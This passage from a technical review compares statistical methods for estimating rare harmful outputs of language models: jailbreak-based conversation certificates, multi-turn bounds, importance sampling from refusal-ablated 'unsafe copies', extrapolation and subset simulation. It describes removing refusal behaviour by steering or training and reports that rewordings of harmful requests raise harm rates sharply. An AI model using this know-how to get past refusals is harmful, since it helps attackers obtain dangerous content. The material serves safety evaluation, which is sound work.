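| **Cybercrime** | | | | |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
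| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |

The highest lower bound is 0.72, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with random questions and jailbreaks. The models tested are an older generation, from 2024 and 2025.

The choice of distribution strongly affects the results, and the effect differs by model. Random questions with jailbreaks produced the most harm from DeepSeek-R1 but the least from Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, where related questions produced much more. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of jailbreaks from the effect of question choice, because only the distribution of random questions included jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues varied the jailbreak probability for a single goal, higher values generally raised the bounds for DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama but hardly affected those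 for Claude or gpt-oss. They also found that models often refused a question asked on its own but answered it in the middle of a conversation, even when the other questions were not directly related.

Wang and colleagues compared their certificates with two fixed tests built from the same questions. They sent the 100 questions separately in one test and as 20 ready-made conversations of five questions each in the other. Over all six models, the certificate's lower bound was more than five percentage points above the rate in the fixed test for 1,078 of the 1,632 specifications (66%) with single questions, but only 173 (11%) with ready-made conversations.

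Most of the difference from single questions could arise because each conversation gives the model five chances to fail. The ready-made conversations are a fairer comparison, but the evidence from them is weaker. If the true rate were 50% in both tests and the 20 ready-made conversations were independent draws, chance alone would produce a gap of this size in about 7% of comparisons. The observed share was well above that for Mistral Large (25%) and DeepSeek-R1 (19%), but only 1% for gpt-oss and Nova Premier. Wang and colleagues also counted only gaps where the certificate gave the higher rate, so their totals leave out any where the ready-made conversations did.

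### What 50 conversations can establish

The high lower bounds are solid evidence of danger under the chosen distribution. DeepSeek-R1's 72.1% corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50, too many for chance or ordinary judge error to explain. Even if GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, an apparent rate of 72.1% would require a true rate of at least 69%. Claude Sonnet 4's chemical and biological results are weaker evidence, because the median corresponds to one flagged conversation in 50, which could be a false alarm.

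The upper bounds are much less informative. The best possible result, no harmful conversations among the 50, gives an interval from zero to 7.1%. Nazeri and colleagues call the lower bound of zero trivial, and the upper bound is too high to help much with rare harms. A certificate from 50 samples can therefore show that a model is unsafe under the distribution, but not that failure is rare.

Wang and colleagues chose 50 samples because the intervals seemed to stabilise at about that number, but intervals keep narrowing as samples are added. Going from 50 samples to 100 reduces the width from 29 percentage points to 20 when the harm rate is near 50%, and halves the upper bound when no sample is harmful. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes 368 conversations without harm. Doing this for all 272 specifications would take about 500,000 questions per model, and a bound of one in 100,000 would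 take about 500 million.

Each of the 40 cybercrime specifications under one distribution also has its own harm rate and its own valid 95% interval, so the medians of the interval bounds don't form a 95% interval for anything. The median interval for DeepSeek-R1, 72.1–93.5%, doesn't match any possible test result, since its bounds are halfway between those for 42 and 43 failures out of 50.

The median can also hide serious failures. Nova Premier's median lower bounds for cybercrime are all 0.1% or less, but in 44 of its 160 cybercrime specifications, the lower bound was more than five percentage points above the single-question rate. Because that rate can't be negative, the certified lower bound on the harm rate was above 5% in each of those 44 cases.

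Averaging the bounds, as in LLMCert-B, has the same fault and also wastes data. The 40 cybercrime specifications under one distribution contain 2,000 conversations in total. Pooling them would estimate the average harm rate over the 40 goals to within about two percentage points, while the published intervals are often more than 25 points wide. A developer who cares about the worst goal needs the separate intervals, corrected for the number of intervals. With a Bonferroni correction for all 272 intervals, 50 conversations with no harmful output give an upper bound of 17% on the harm rate.

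The certificate bounds the probability that a random conversation is harmful, but Wang and colleagues also use it to count dangerous question sequences. In their example, they take an interval of 40% to 60% to mean that at least 0.4 × n of the n possible sequences can lead to a catastrophic response. This would follow if all sequences were equally likely and each one either always or never led to harm, but neither condition holds for the graph paths. The program chooses uniformly among the available neighbours at each step, so paths with fewer choices are more likely. A path with two choices at each of its four steps is 10,000 times as likely as one with twenty. A small number of likely paths could therefore account for the whole 40%, and the number of dangerous sequences could be much lower than 0.4 × n. It could also be much higher, because the responses are random and a rate of 40% could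 mean that every sequence leads to harm 40% of the time.

All of these probabilities apply to a distribution of conversations that the researchers designed. Nobody knows how often real users hold such conversations, or how closely real attackers' questions resemble the ones in the graph. If one conversation in 10,000 were like those in the cybercrime graph, with a harm rate of 72%, such conversations would add about seven harmful conversations per 100,000 to the overall rate. The certificate provides the harm rate, but estimating how often such conversations occur requires data on real use.

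In tests on one goal, longer conversations raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, so a certificate for five-turn conversations should not be applied to nine-turn ones. Changing the similarity limits or the number of questions in the graph made little difference.

### Writing specifications as programs

Other people can check or repeat a certificate only if its distribution is defined exactly. Lumos is a programming language for writing such definitions. A Lumos program defines a graph, samples nodes from it with chosen weights, turns them into prompts and passes the model's responses to a judge. One line sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the type of interval, and the last line gives the condition to count. Lumos runs the program from the same starting state for every sample, which keeps the samples independent within the program itself. However, Lumos can't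 check whether an outside judge is accurate or remembers earlier conversations.

Chaudhary and colleagues wrote the distributions from both LLMCert-B and C3LLM as Lumos programs. Changing only a few lines turns a plain graph path into an adaptive conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct programs for all six specifications in the paper from plain English descriptions that the researchers revised up to three times. The programs were about half as long as equivalent Python programs.

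Even with an exact program, the result can be described misleadingly. In one new specification, Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images, had to say whether a right turn was possible in simulated driving scenes. The correct answer was always yes. The 95% interval for the rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the wrong answers as unsafe, but a model that declines to turn on a clear road is being too cautious. The certificate bounds only the rate of wrong answers, so whether those answers are dangerous has to be judged separately.

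Lumos can also use more information from each prompt than whether one response was harmful. In a privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues combined it with Beaver, a program that computes limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt reveals private data. For each of ten specifications, they drew 50 random prompts and calculated an interval for the average probability. For the model Qwen3 4B, the ten intervals for the probability of keeping an email address private averaged 52% to 76%, and they conclude from this that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing it. This is again an average of intervals, so the 95% confidence does not apply to it.

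When they instead sampled one response to each prompt with the model's default settings, the interval for keeping the address private was 94% to 99%. The two results are compatible because Beaver's limits cover every response the model could generate, while the sampled responses came only from the default way of choosing tokens.

### Building bounds for long conversations from single turns

Testing long conversations is expensive, so it is tempting to test single turns and multiply the results. Suppose that at every turn, whatever has happened so far, a model that has been safe up to then stays safe with probability at least p. The probability that it stays safe for k turns is then at least

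p × p × … × p = p^k.

The turns need not be independent, because p is the worst case over every safe state the conversation could be in. But the bound weakens quickly. With p = 0.99, it is 0.90 after 10 turns, 0.82 after 20, and 0.37 after 100. With p = 0.95, it is 0.36 after 20.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* that no bound tighter than p^k holds in general, because p^k is exact when each turn fails with the same probability regardless of what came before. A tighter bound therefore needs extra assumptions about how conversations develop, and they propose two.

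One assumption is that conversations fall into a few modes and seldom move between them. Liu and colleagues convert each conversation so far into a point in a mathematical space and group nearby points into modes. They then estimate the probability of remaining safe within each mode and during each change of mode. The bound for k turns is

(1/κ) × min over routes of [ product of in-mode safety for turns that stay in a mode × product of transition safety for turns that change mode ],

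where κ is the largest number of modes that overlap at any point. In their example of 20 turns with three mode changes, in-mode safety is 0.98 and transition safety is 0.7. The bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 0.24, compared with 0.12 from multiplying a worst-case safety of 0.9 twenty times.

By Liu and colleagues' own definitions, however, the worst-case safety can't be 0.9 if some turns are only 0.7 safe. The gain in the example depends on limiting the attacker to three mode changes. An attacker who could force a change at every turn would reduce the bound to 0.7^20, which is less than 0.001. Even with a limit, the mode bound can be weaker than the one from simple multiplication. When they used a worst-case safety of 0.95 and kept the same in-mode and transition values, simple multiplication gave a higher bound in nine of the 12 listed combinations of conversation length and number of changes.

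The other assumption, safety persistence, concerns the distance between the current conversation and the nearest unsafe one. It requires that, from any safe state and against any permitted attacker, the next turn is safe and keeps at least a fixed share of that distance with probability at least β. The bound over k turns is then β^k. However, β can't be greater than p, because a turn can't be more likely to be safe and keep its distance than to be safe. The condition under which Liu and colleagues present the bound as an improvement, β > p, is therefore never met. Their combined formula multiplies the mode bound by a further β for each change of mode, so it can't exceed the mode bound either.

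For Llama-2-7B-Chat over five turns, Liu and colleagues report 0.29 from simple multiplication, 0.31 from persistence, 0.34 from modes and 0.36 from the combined formula. These results exceed both limits, since persistence should give no more than multiplication, and the combined formula no more than modes. At least part of the reported improvement must therefore come from estimation error or from a calculation that differs from the theorems.

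The theorems require the worst case, but the experiments used random samples, which is a problem for the whole approach. Liu and colleagues tested 100 randomly altered prompts per mode and used the share of safe responses as their estimate. A random sample can measure an average, but it will usually miss a rare state in which the model is much less safe. Even for the average, 100 samples are too few for long conversations. If all 100 responses were safe, the one-sided 95% lower bound on safety per turn would be 97%, which gives only 55% over 20 turns.

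The guarantee also covers only attackers who change a few characters of a given message, up to five in the main tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't extend to attackers who change a conversation's meaning by steering it gradually towards a harmful subject. They ran 100 scripted attacks of this sort per setting, and the models stayed safe more often than the bounds required. GPT-4o, for example, stayed safe through ten turns in 62% of trials, against a bound of 32%. This is weak evidence that the bounds hold for such attacks, since any sufficiently low bound would pass the same test.

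When a tester can sample from the distribution, multiplying per-turn rates doesn't save any work either. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of 20-turn conversations are harmful takes 299 sampled conversations with no harm, or 5,980 turns. Getting the same bound by multiplication requires showing that the failure rate per turn is below 0.05%, which also takes about 6,000 turns without harm. Sampling whole conversations needs no assumption about modes or persistence.

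## Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model

Every method so far waits for harmful outputs to appear at their natural rate, which takes very large samples when harm is rare. A random sample of n responses contains about n × p harmful ones, and the standard error of the estimated rate, as a share of p, is

√((1 − p) / (n × p)), or about 1/√(n × p) when p is small.

Estimating the probability with an error of 10% takes about 100 harmful responses. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, the tester has to sample a million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate that a rate of one in a billion would require about 100 billion samples. Rougher estimates need fewer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest about a million samples for a probability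 of one in 100,000, which gives about ten harmful responses and an error of 32%. A tester who wants the query risk of each prompt has to repeat this sampling for every prompt.

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed by drawing them from a proposal model, an altered copy that often gives harmful answers, and then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

### How the reweighting works

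Fix a prompt. Let P(y) be the probability that the target model (the one under test) gives the response y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels y harmful and 0 otherwise. The query risk p is the total probability of all harmful responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) doesn't change it:

p = Σ P(y) × h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y).

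The last expression is an average over responses from the proposal model. The tester can therefore draw n responses from that model and compute

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y) / Q(y).

The ratio w(y) is the importance weight. A harmful response that the proposal model gives 1,000 times as often as the target counts for a thousandth of a response. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful response that the target can. Its variance is

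(1/n) × [ Σ P(y)² × h(y) / Q(y) − p² ].

Importance sampling can have lower or higher variance than plain sampling, depending on the proposal (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*). The variance is zero when Q(y) = P(y) × h(y) / p. This ideal proposal produces only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target does, so every weight equals p and a single draw gives p exactly. Nobody can build it without already knowing p, but a good proposal approximates it by making harmful responses common while preserving their relative probabilities.

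Suppose the target's harmful answers to some request come in two kinds, and the proposal model makes both 5,000 times as common.

| Kind of response | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a disclaimer | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful, straight away | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 |
| Harmless | 99,990 in 100,000 | 50% | 2 |

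Among 1,000 draws from the proposal, about 500 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct risk of one in 10,000. The relative error is about 3%, and plain sampling would need ten million responses to match it.

The last row matters if the judge makes mistakes, because one harmless response wrongly flagged as harmful would add 2/1,000 to the estimate, or 20 times the true risk. On average, false positives inflate the estimate as much as they do in plain sampling, so reweighting doesn't correct for the judge's errors. The weights do help people choose which flags to check first, since a few flags with very large weights can dominate the result.

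### Early tests on random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling on a simpler problem, in which the randomness came from the prompt. Their models always chose the most likely next token, and the inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as Python code, Spanish words or hexadecimal characters. They estimated how often the model's next token would be a particular target token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and up to 256 target tokens per distribution with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 2^16 (65,536) runs, too few for most of the target tokens to appear even once under plain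 sampling.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling over inputs. One used gradients to measure how much each input token raised the target's score, and sampled helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that raised the score only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations without looking for any input that produced the target. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, split each of 65,536 activation vectors into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part. This gave about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and the method's estimate was the share of these that would produce the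 target.

The table gives the average loss. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
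| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and its random-walk version did best on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which many methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve that replaced zeros with a positive number. They fitted the curve using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero. They found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because none of the inputs it sampled produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, so it ranked higher under losses that penalize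 underestimates heavily and lower under symmetric ones.

Importance sampling depends on finding examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No practical search can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability. They also note that testers can turn any red-teaming method into importance sampling if they can calculate how likely each attack was under both distributions.

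### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues extended the method to full responses to harmful requests. They first showed how much a single answer misses by comparing each model's most likely answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.0. They used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one most likely answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
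|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With only a few answers sampled per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 1,000 answers per request it gave them to more.

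With so many answers per request, even a very accurate judge could produce figures like these by mistake. If every answer were harmless, a false positive rate of one in 7,400 would be enough to flag at least one answer to 74% of requests. The results for Olmo suggest that the judge's rate is lower. For 82% of the requests, it flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers, so if false positives were equally likely on every request, their rate on Olmo's answers could be at most about one in 50,000. The judge might still make more mistakes on Llama's answers, which may be worded differently.

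### Building and tuning the proposal model

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it generates text. For harmful requests, they weakened the pattern of activations associated with refusing. Steering suits the estimator because its strength is adjustable and the steered copy still assigns a probability to every response.

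Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but also less like the target's own harmful answers, so the weights vary more. Two further settings keep the copy close to the target. One mixes the two models at every token, taking a share b of the next-token probabilities from the target and the rest from the steered copy. The other switches back to the target after the first t tokens. The weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens,

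w(y) = Π P(yⱼ | earlier tokens) / Q(yⱼ | earlier tokens),

and after the switch every ratio is exactly 1. Only the first t tokens can then make the weights vary. Switching is useful if the opening words largely decide whether the model refuses.

To choose the steering strength, b and t, Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. They drew k responses from proposal models with random settings, had the judge label them, and chose the settings φ that minimised

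−(1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ) × log Q_φ(yᵢ),

where the weights are relative to the models that produced the responses. This favours the copy that gives the highest probability to the harmful responses that the target itself is most likely to produce. Up to sampling error, it minimises a standard measure of distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) from the ideal proposal to the copy. Testing another setting doesn't require new responses, only the probabilities it would have given to the existing ones. They tuned on 10% of the requests and used the same settings for all of them. For every target model, the chosen copy had a lower error than copies with other steering strengths.

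Most estimates from 1,000 of the copy's responses per request agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling, and they estimated risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. They also steered two of the models towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

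These comparisons provide little evidence about risks far below one in 10,000, because the reference values are also estimates. At a risk of one in 1,000, about ten of the 10,000 answers would be harmful, and the 95% interval for the estimated risk would run from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000. A request with a true risk of one in 100,000 would have a 10% chance of being included, and if it was, its reference value would be at least ten times too high. Their reported risk of five in a trillion for one of Phi-4's answers to a hate-speech request therefore has no support from plain sampling.

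### Harmless rewording

Reducing the compute needed for each estimate made it practical to compare many versions of the same request. Angell and colleagues used xAI's model Grok-3 to reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, and the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. On the hate-speech request where Phi-4's risk rose to 19%, the worst rewording raised the risk from 1.3 in ten million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

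The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked these figures by plain sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 ordinary responses to the original and to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording a request can therefore raise its risk, so a risk of one in a million for one wording doesn't show that the same question is safe in other words. A tester has to estimate the risk for many wordings. Angell and colleagues also used such a set of estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen requests.

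### Training the copy

Steering needs examples of the harmful behaviour, and the tuning formula ignores every response that isn't harmful. For an event so rare that no setting produces it, there would be nothing to tune on. Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, instead trains the copy's weights. It starts from a formula for the variance of the estimate,

(p²/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ],

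where r is the share of the copy's responses in which the event occurs. D, a chi-square divergence, measures how far the copy's mix of event responses differs from the target's. The first term falls as the event becomes common, and the second is zero when the copy keeps the target's proportions. In the worked example above, r is 0.5 and D is zero, so the variance is p²/n.

At each training step, the method draws 128 responses from the current copy and adjusts the copy to raise a score that stands in for the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, the score is the average log-probability of that word. A penalty limits how far the copy's next-token probabilities move from the target's at each token. The method strengthens the penalty when the weights on the sampled responses become too uneven and weakens it when they are more even than necessary. After 300 steps, or 38,400 responses,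 the tester freezes the copy and draws fresh responses for the estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion. Most of their events were the appearance of a given token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose these because they could calculate the true probability precisely, even at one in a billion, by adding up the probability the model assigns to the token at each step, whether or not the model produces it. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million in 50-token texts, bringing 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth took about 1,100 responses from the trained copy, compared with 92 million with plain sampling. Including training time, the trained copy reduced computing time about 950-fold, and 1,750-fold in ten-token texts.

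When events are more common, training the unsafe copy uses more compute than it saves. The table shows five events in which GPT-2 Small had to produce three given words in order within ten tokens, again with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed per sample from the copy | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 12 | 0.02 times (a loss) |
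| 1 in 9,700 | 113 | 0.4 times (a loss) |
| 1 in 33,000 | 388 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 174,000 | 1,020 | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 | 35 times |

When the three words could come in any order, the copy had to cover more ways of producing the event, and the largest saving in computing time was only 11-fold.

None of these events was a harmful behaviour, and all had an obvious score to train on. For an agent that first gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the delete command alone, but no one has yet shown that the method works on such an event. A score that is too narrow is worse than one that is too broad, because training may miss some of the ways the failure happens. A broad score wastes samples, since the judge will discard responses that don't meet the full definition.

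### Extrapolating from the copy to the original

Another approach drops the weights altogether. In a forum report, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri took Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal behaviour removed, and blended the scores that the two models give to each possible next token:

blended score = α × original + (1 − α) × altered copy.

The blend is the altered copy at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The researchers measured how often the blend complied with a harmful request at values of α where compliance was common. Once the rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1 to predict the original model's rate. For example, if the rate were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the prediction would be 0.1%.

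The test used HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The aim was to identify which of them the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 responses. Extrapolation separated these requests from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses (or "rollouts"). This result is about sorting requests, which is easier than estimating how often the model complies with each one, because a method could rank every request correctly and still estimate all the rates ten times too low.

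Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this test. But Pernice and Aranguri used the fully altered copy as their proposal model, without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues found important, so the result doesn't settle which approach is better. Extrapolation can also be biased. With at most 100 responses at each value of α, it can't measure rates much below 1%, so predicting a rate of one in 100,000 means extending the line three orders of magnitude below the rates it can measure. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. But the method can handle any pass/fail test, such as whether an automated red-teaming program succeeds over several turns, without computing a weight for the whole exchange.

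### Why an unbiased estimate can be far too low

In the worked example, a proposal model altered to stop refusing might hardly ever write a disclaimer.

| Kind of response | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a disclaimer | 8 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| Harmful, straight away | 2 in 100,000 | 49.99% | 0.00004 |
| Harmless | 99,990 in 100,000 | 50% | 2 |

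In 90% of tests with 1,000 draws, no harmful answer with a disclaimer appears. The tester then sees about 500 harmful answers without a disclaimer and estimates the risk at 2 in 100,000, with an apparent relative error of 3%, when the true risk is five times that. In most of the remaining tests, one harmful answer with a disclaimer appears, and its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 82 in 100,000, about eight times the true risk. The average over all tests equals the true risk, but no single test is likely to come close. The true relative error is about 250%, and sampling from the copy is only 1.6 times as efficient as plain sampling.

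The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem. For weighted samples, the effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls towards one when a single weight dominates. In the typical test above, all the harmful answers have the same weight, so their effective sample size is a perfect 500 out of 500. Another common check is that the weights of all responses, harmful or not, should average about 1. They do, because the missing kind of answer would change that average by only 0.00008. A bad diagnostic is good evidence of trouble, but a good one can't rule out failures that the copy never produced. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and use the effective sample size only to adjust the penalty during training.

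Repeating the test a few times may not help, since most repetitions will miss the same answers and give similar estimates. Yang and colleagues found that even the mean squared error over repeated estimates could mislead. For one token with a probability of about one in ten billion, their estimates were the most scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure the token showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling. An underestimate can never add an error of more than 1 on that scale, and the rare overestimates that would have revealed the problem didn't occur. A more useful check is to build a second copy in a different way, for instance by fine-tuning instead of steering. If the two estimates differ by more than their errors allow, at least one copy is missing some answers.

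Long responses make uneven weights more likely, because each weight is the product of the ratios for every token. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. The effective sample size is then about 37% of the number of draws for 100-token responses, and about 1/22,000 of the number of draws for 1,000-token responses.

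### Putting a limit on the weights

A simple precaution stops importance sampling from doing much worse than plain sampling. Before each response, the tester picks one of the two models at random, the target with probability a and the unsafe copy with probability 1 − a, and the chosen model writes the whole response. If S(y) is the copy's probability of the response y, the mixture's is

Q(y) = a × P(y) + (1 − a) × S(y) ≥ a × P(y), so w(y) ≤ 1/a.

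With a = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, however long the response is. The variance is then at most p/(a × n), so in the worst case the tester needs about 1/a times as many samples as with plain sampling.

Mixing token by token, as Angell and colleagues did, gives a much weaker limit. With a share b from the target at every token, each token's ratio is at most 1/b, and the weight of a response of L tokens is at most

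(1/b)^L.

The limit, (1/b)^L, is about 10^30 for b = 0.5 and L = 100 tokens. It is still about 23,000 for b = 0.99 and L = 1,000. If sampling switches back to the target model after t tokens, t replaces L in the formula, so the limit for b = 0.5 and t = 10 is 1,024.

Once the weights have a known limit, standard inequalities for bounded quantities, such as Hoeffding's and Bernstein's, give confidence bounds that hold for any sample size. These bounds are disappointing as evidence of safety. Every response from the whole-response mixture is harmful with probability at least a × p, so n draws with no harmful response give a 95% upper bound of

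p ≤ 3/(a × n),

which is weaker than the 3/n from plain sampling. Finding harmful responses doesn't remove this limit. If the target has a kind of failure that the copy never produces, it can appear only in the a × n or so responses that the target wrote. Without an assumption about what the copy covers, those are the only responses that count against an unseen failure, and a tester can't rule out a risk of one in a million with fewer than about three million of them.

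Lower bounds don't have this problem. The tester chooses a ceiling for the weights in advance and reduces any larger weight to that ceiling, which can only lower the average. In the first version of the example, with a ceiling of 0.0002, a tester who finds 500 harmful answers in 1,000 draws can be 95% confident that the risk is at least 9.5 in 100,000. Plain sampling with 1,000 responses would most likely have found no harmful answers. In the second version, with a ceiling of 0.00004, the typical test gives a lower bound of 1.9 in 100,000, which is correct but well below the real risk. Importance sampling can show with few samples that a model is dangerous, but a low estimate is only as reliable as the copy's coverage of the model's harmful answers.

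### What the tester needs from the model

All of these weights require P(y), the target's probability for every token of every sampled response, under the same temperature and other sampling settings users will get. Steering or training a copy also requires access to the model's parameters. Developers have both, as does anyone studying an open-weight model, but an outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers can't use the method. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposal models that need only output probabilities, which a company could share without releasing the parameters.

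They also describe two untested extensions. For a model that reasons before it answers, the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. For a conversation, the weight is a product over all the model's turns. The probabilities of the simulated user's messages cancel, because the user follows the same rule whichever model is answering. In both cases the text is much longer than a single short reply, so the weights will be harder to control.

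A tester who has the token probabilities can also use them to get a more precise estimate from the same responses. At each step of a sampled text, Re and colleagues replace the effect of the sampled token with the average effect over all the tokens that could have appeared there. This reduced the variance of an existing importance-sampling estimator by a median of 12%, which they equate to about 900,000 extra responses in that experiment.

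## Breaking a rare event into likelier stages

Importance sampling needs an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. Splitting concentrates on rare outputs without one. The tester chooses a score S that rises as an output gets closer to the harmful event and sets increasing levels L₁ to Lₘ, with harm starting at Lₘ. The tester then estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one below:

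p = Pr[S ≥ L₁] × Pr[S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[S ≥ Lₘ | S ≥ Lₘ₋₁].

This equation is exact for any choice of levels, because an output above one level is also above all the lower ones. Each factor can be large enough to measure with a small sample, even when the product is tiny.

Suppose there are six levels and the chance of passing each is 0.1, so the product is one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per level, each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six variances add up to about 0.054, which gives a relative error of 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million samples for the same precision, while splitting uses 6,000. Reaching one in a billion takes three more levels and raises the error to 28%.

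In practice the samples are not independent. The tester cannot directly sample outputs that have already passed level three, so they copy the outputs that passed it and vary the copies, which still resemble the originals. If 1,000 such samples give only as much information as 200 independent ones at every level after the first, the error in the example rises to 48%.

Au and Beck introduced this approach as subset simulation in 2001, and engineers have since used it to estimate how often structures fail. Subset simulation varies the copies with a Markov chain, a random walk that proposes a small change to a sample and either accepts it or keeps the old version. In this method, the chain rejects any change that would take the score below the current level.

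### Splitting prompts and populations of users

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply subset simulation, almost unchanged, to prompts. They draw 200 random numbers from a bell curve and convert them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small open model. The score is the length of the response, and the rare event is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power.

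For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 335 of the last 1,000 samples reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. This took 3,700 queries, because each level after the first reuses 100 samples from the one before. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response.

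Eshra and colleagues also estimated 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and, on a common set of prompts, 0.13% to 100% for ten open models. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events.

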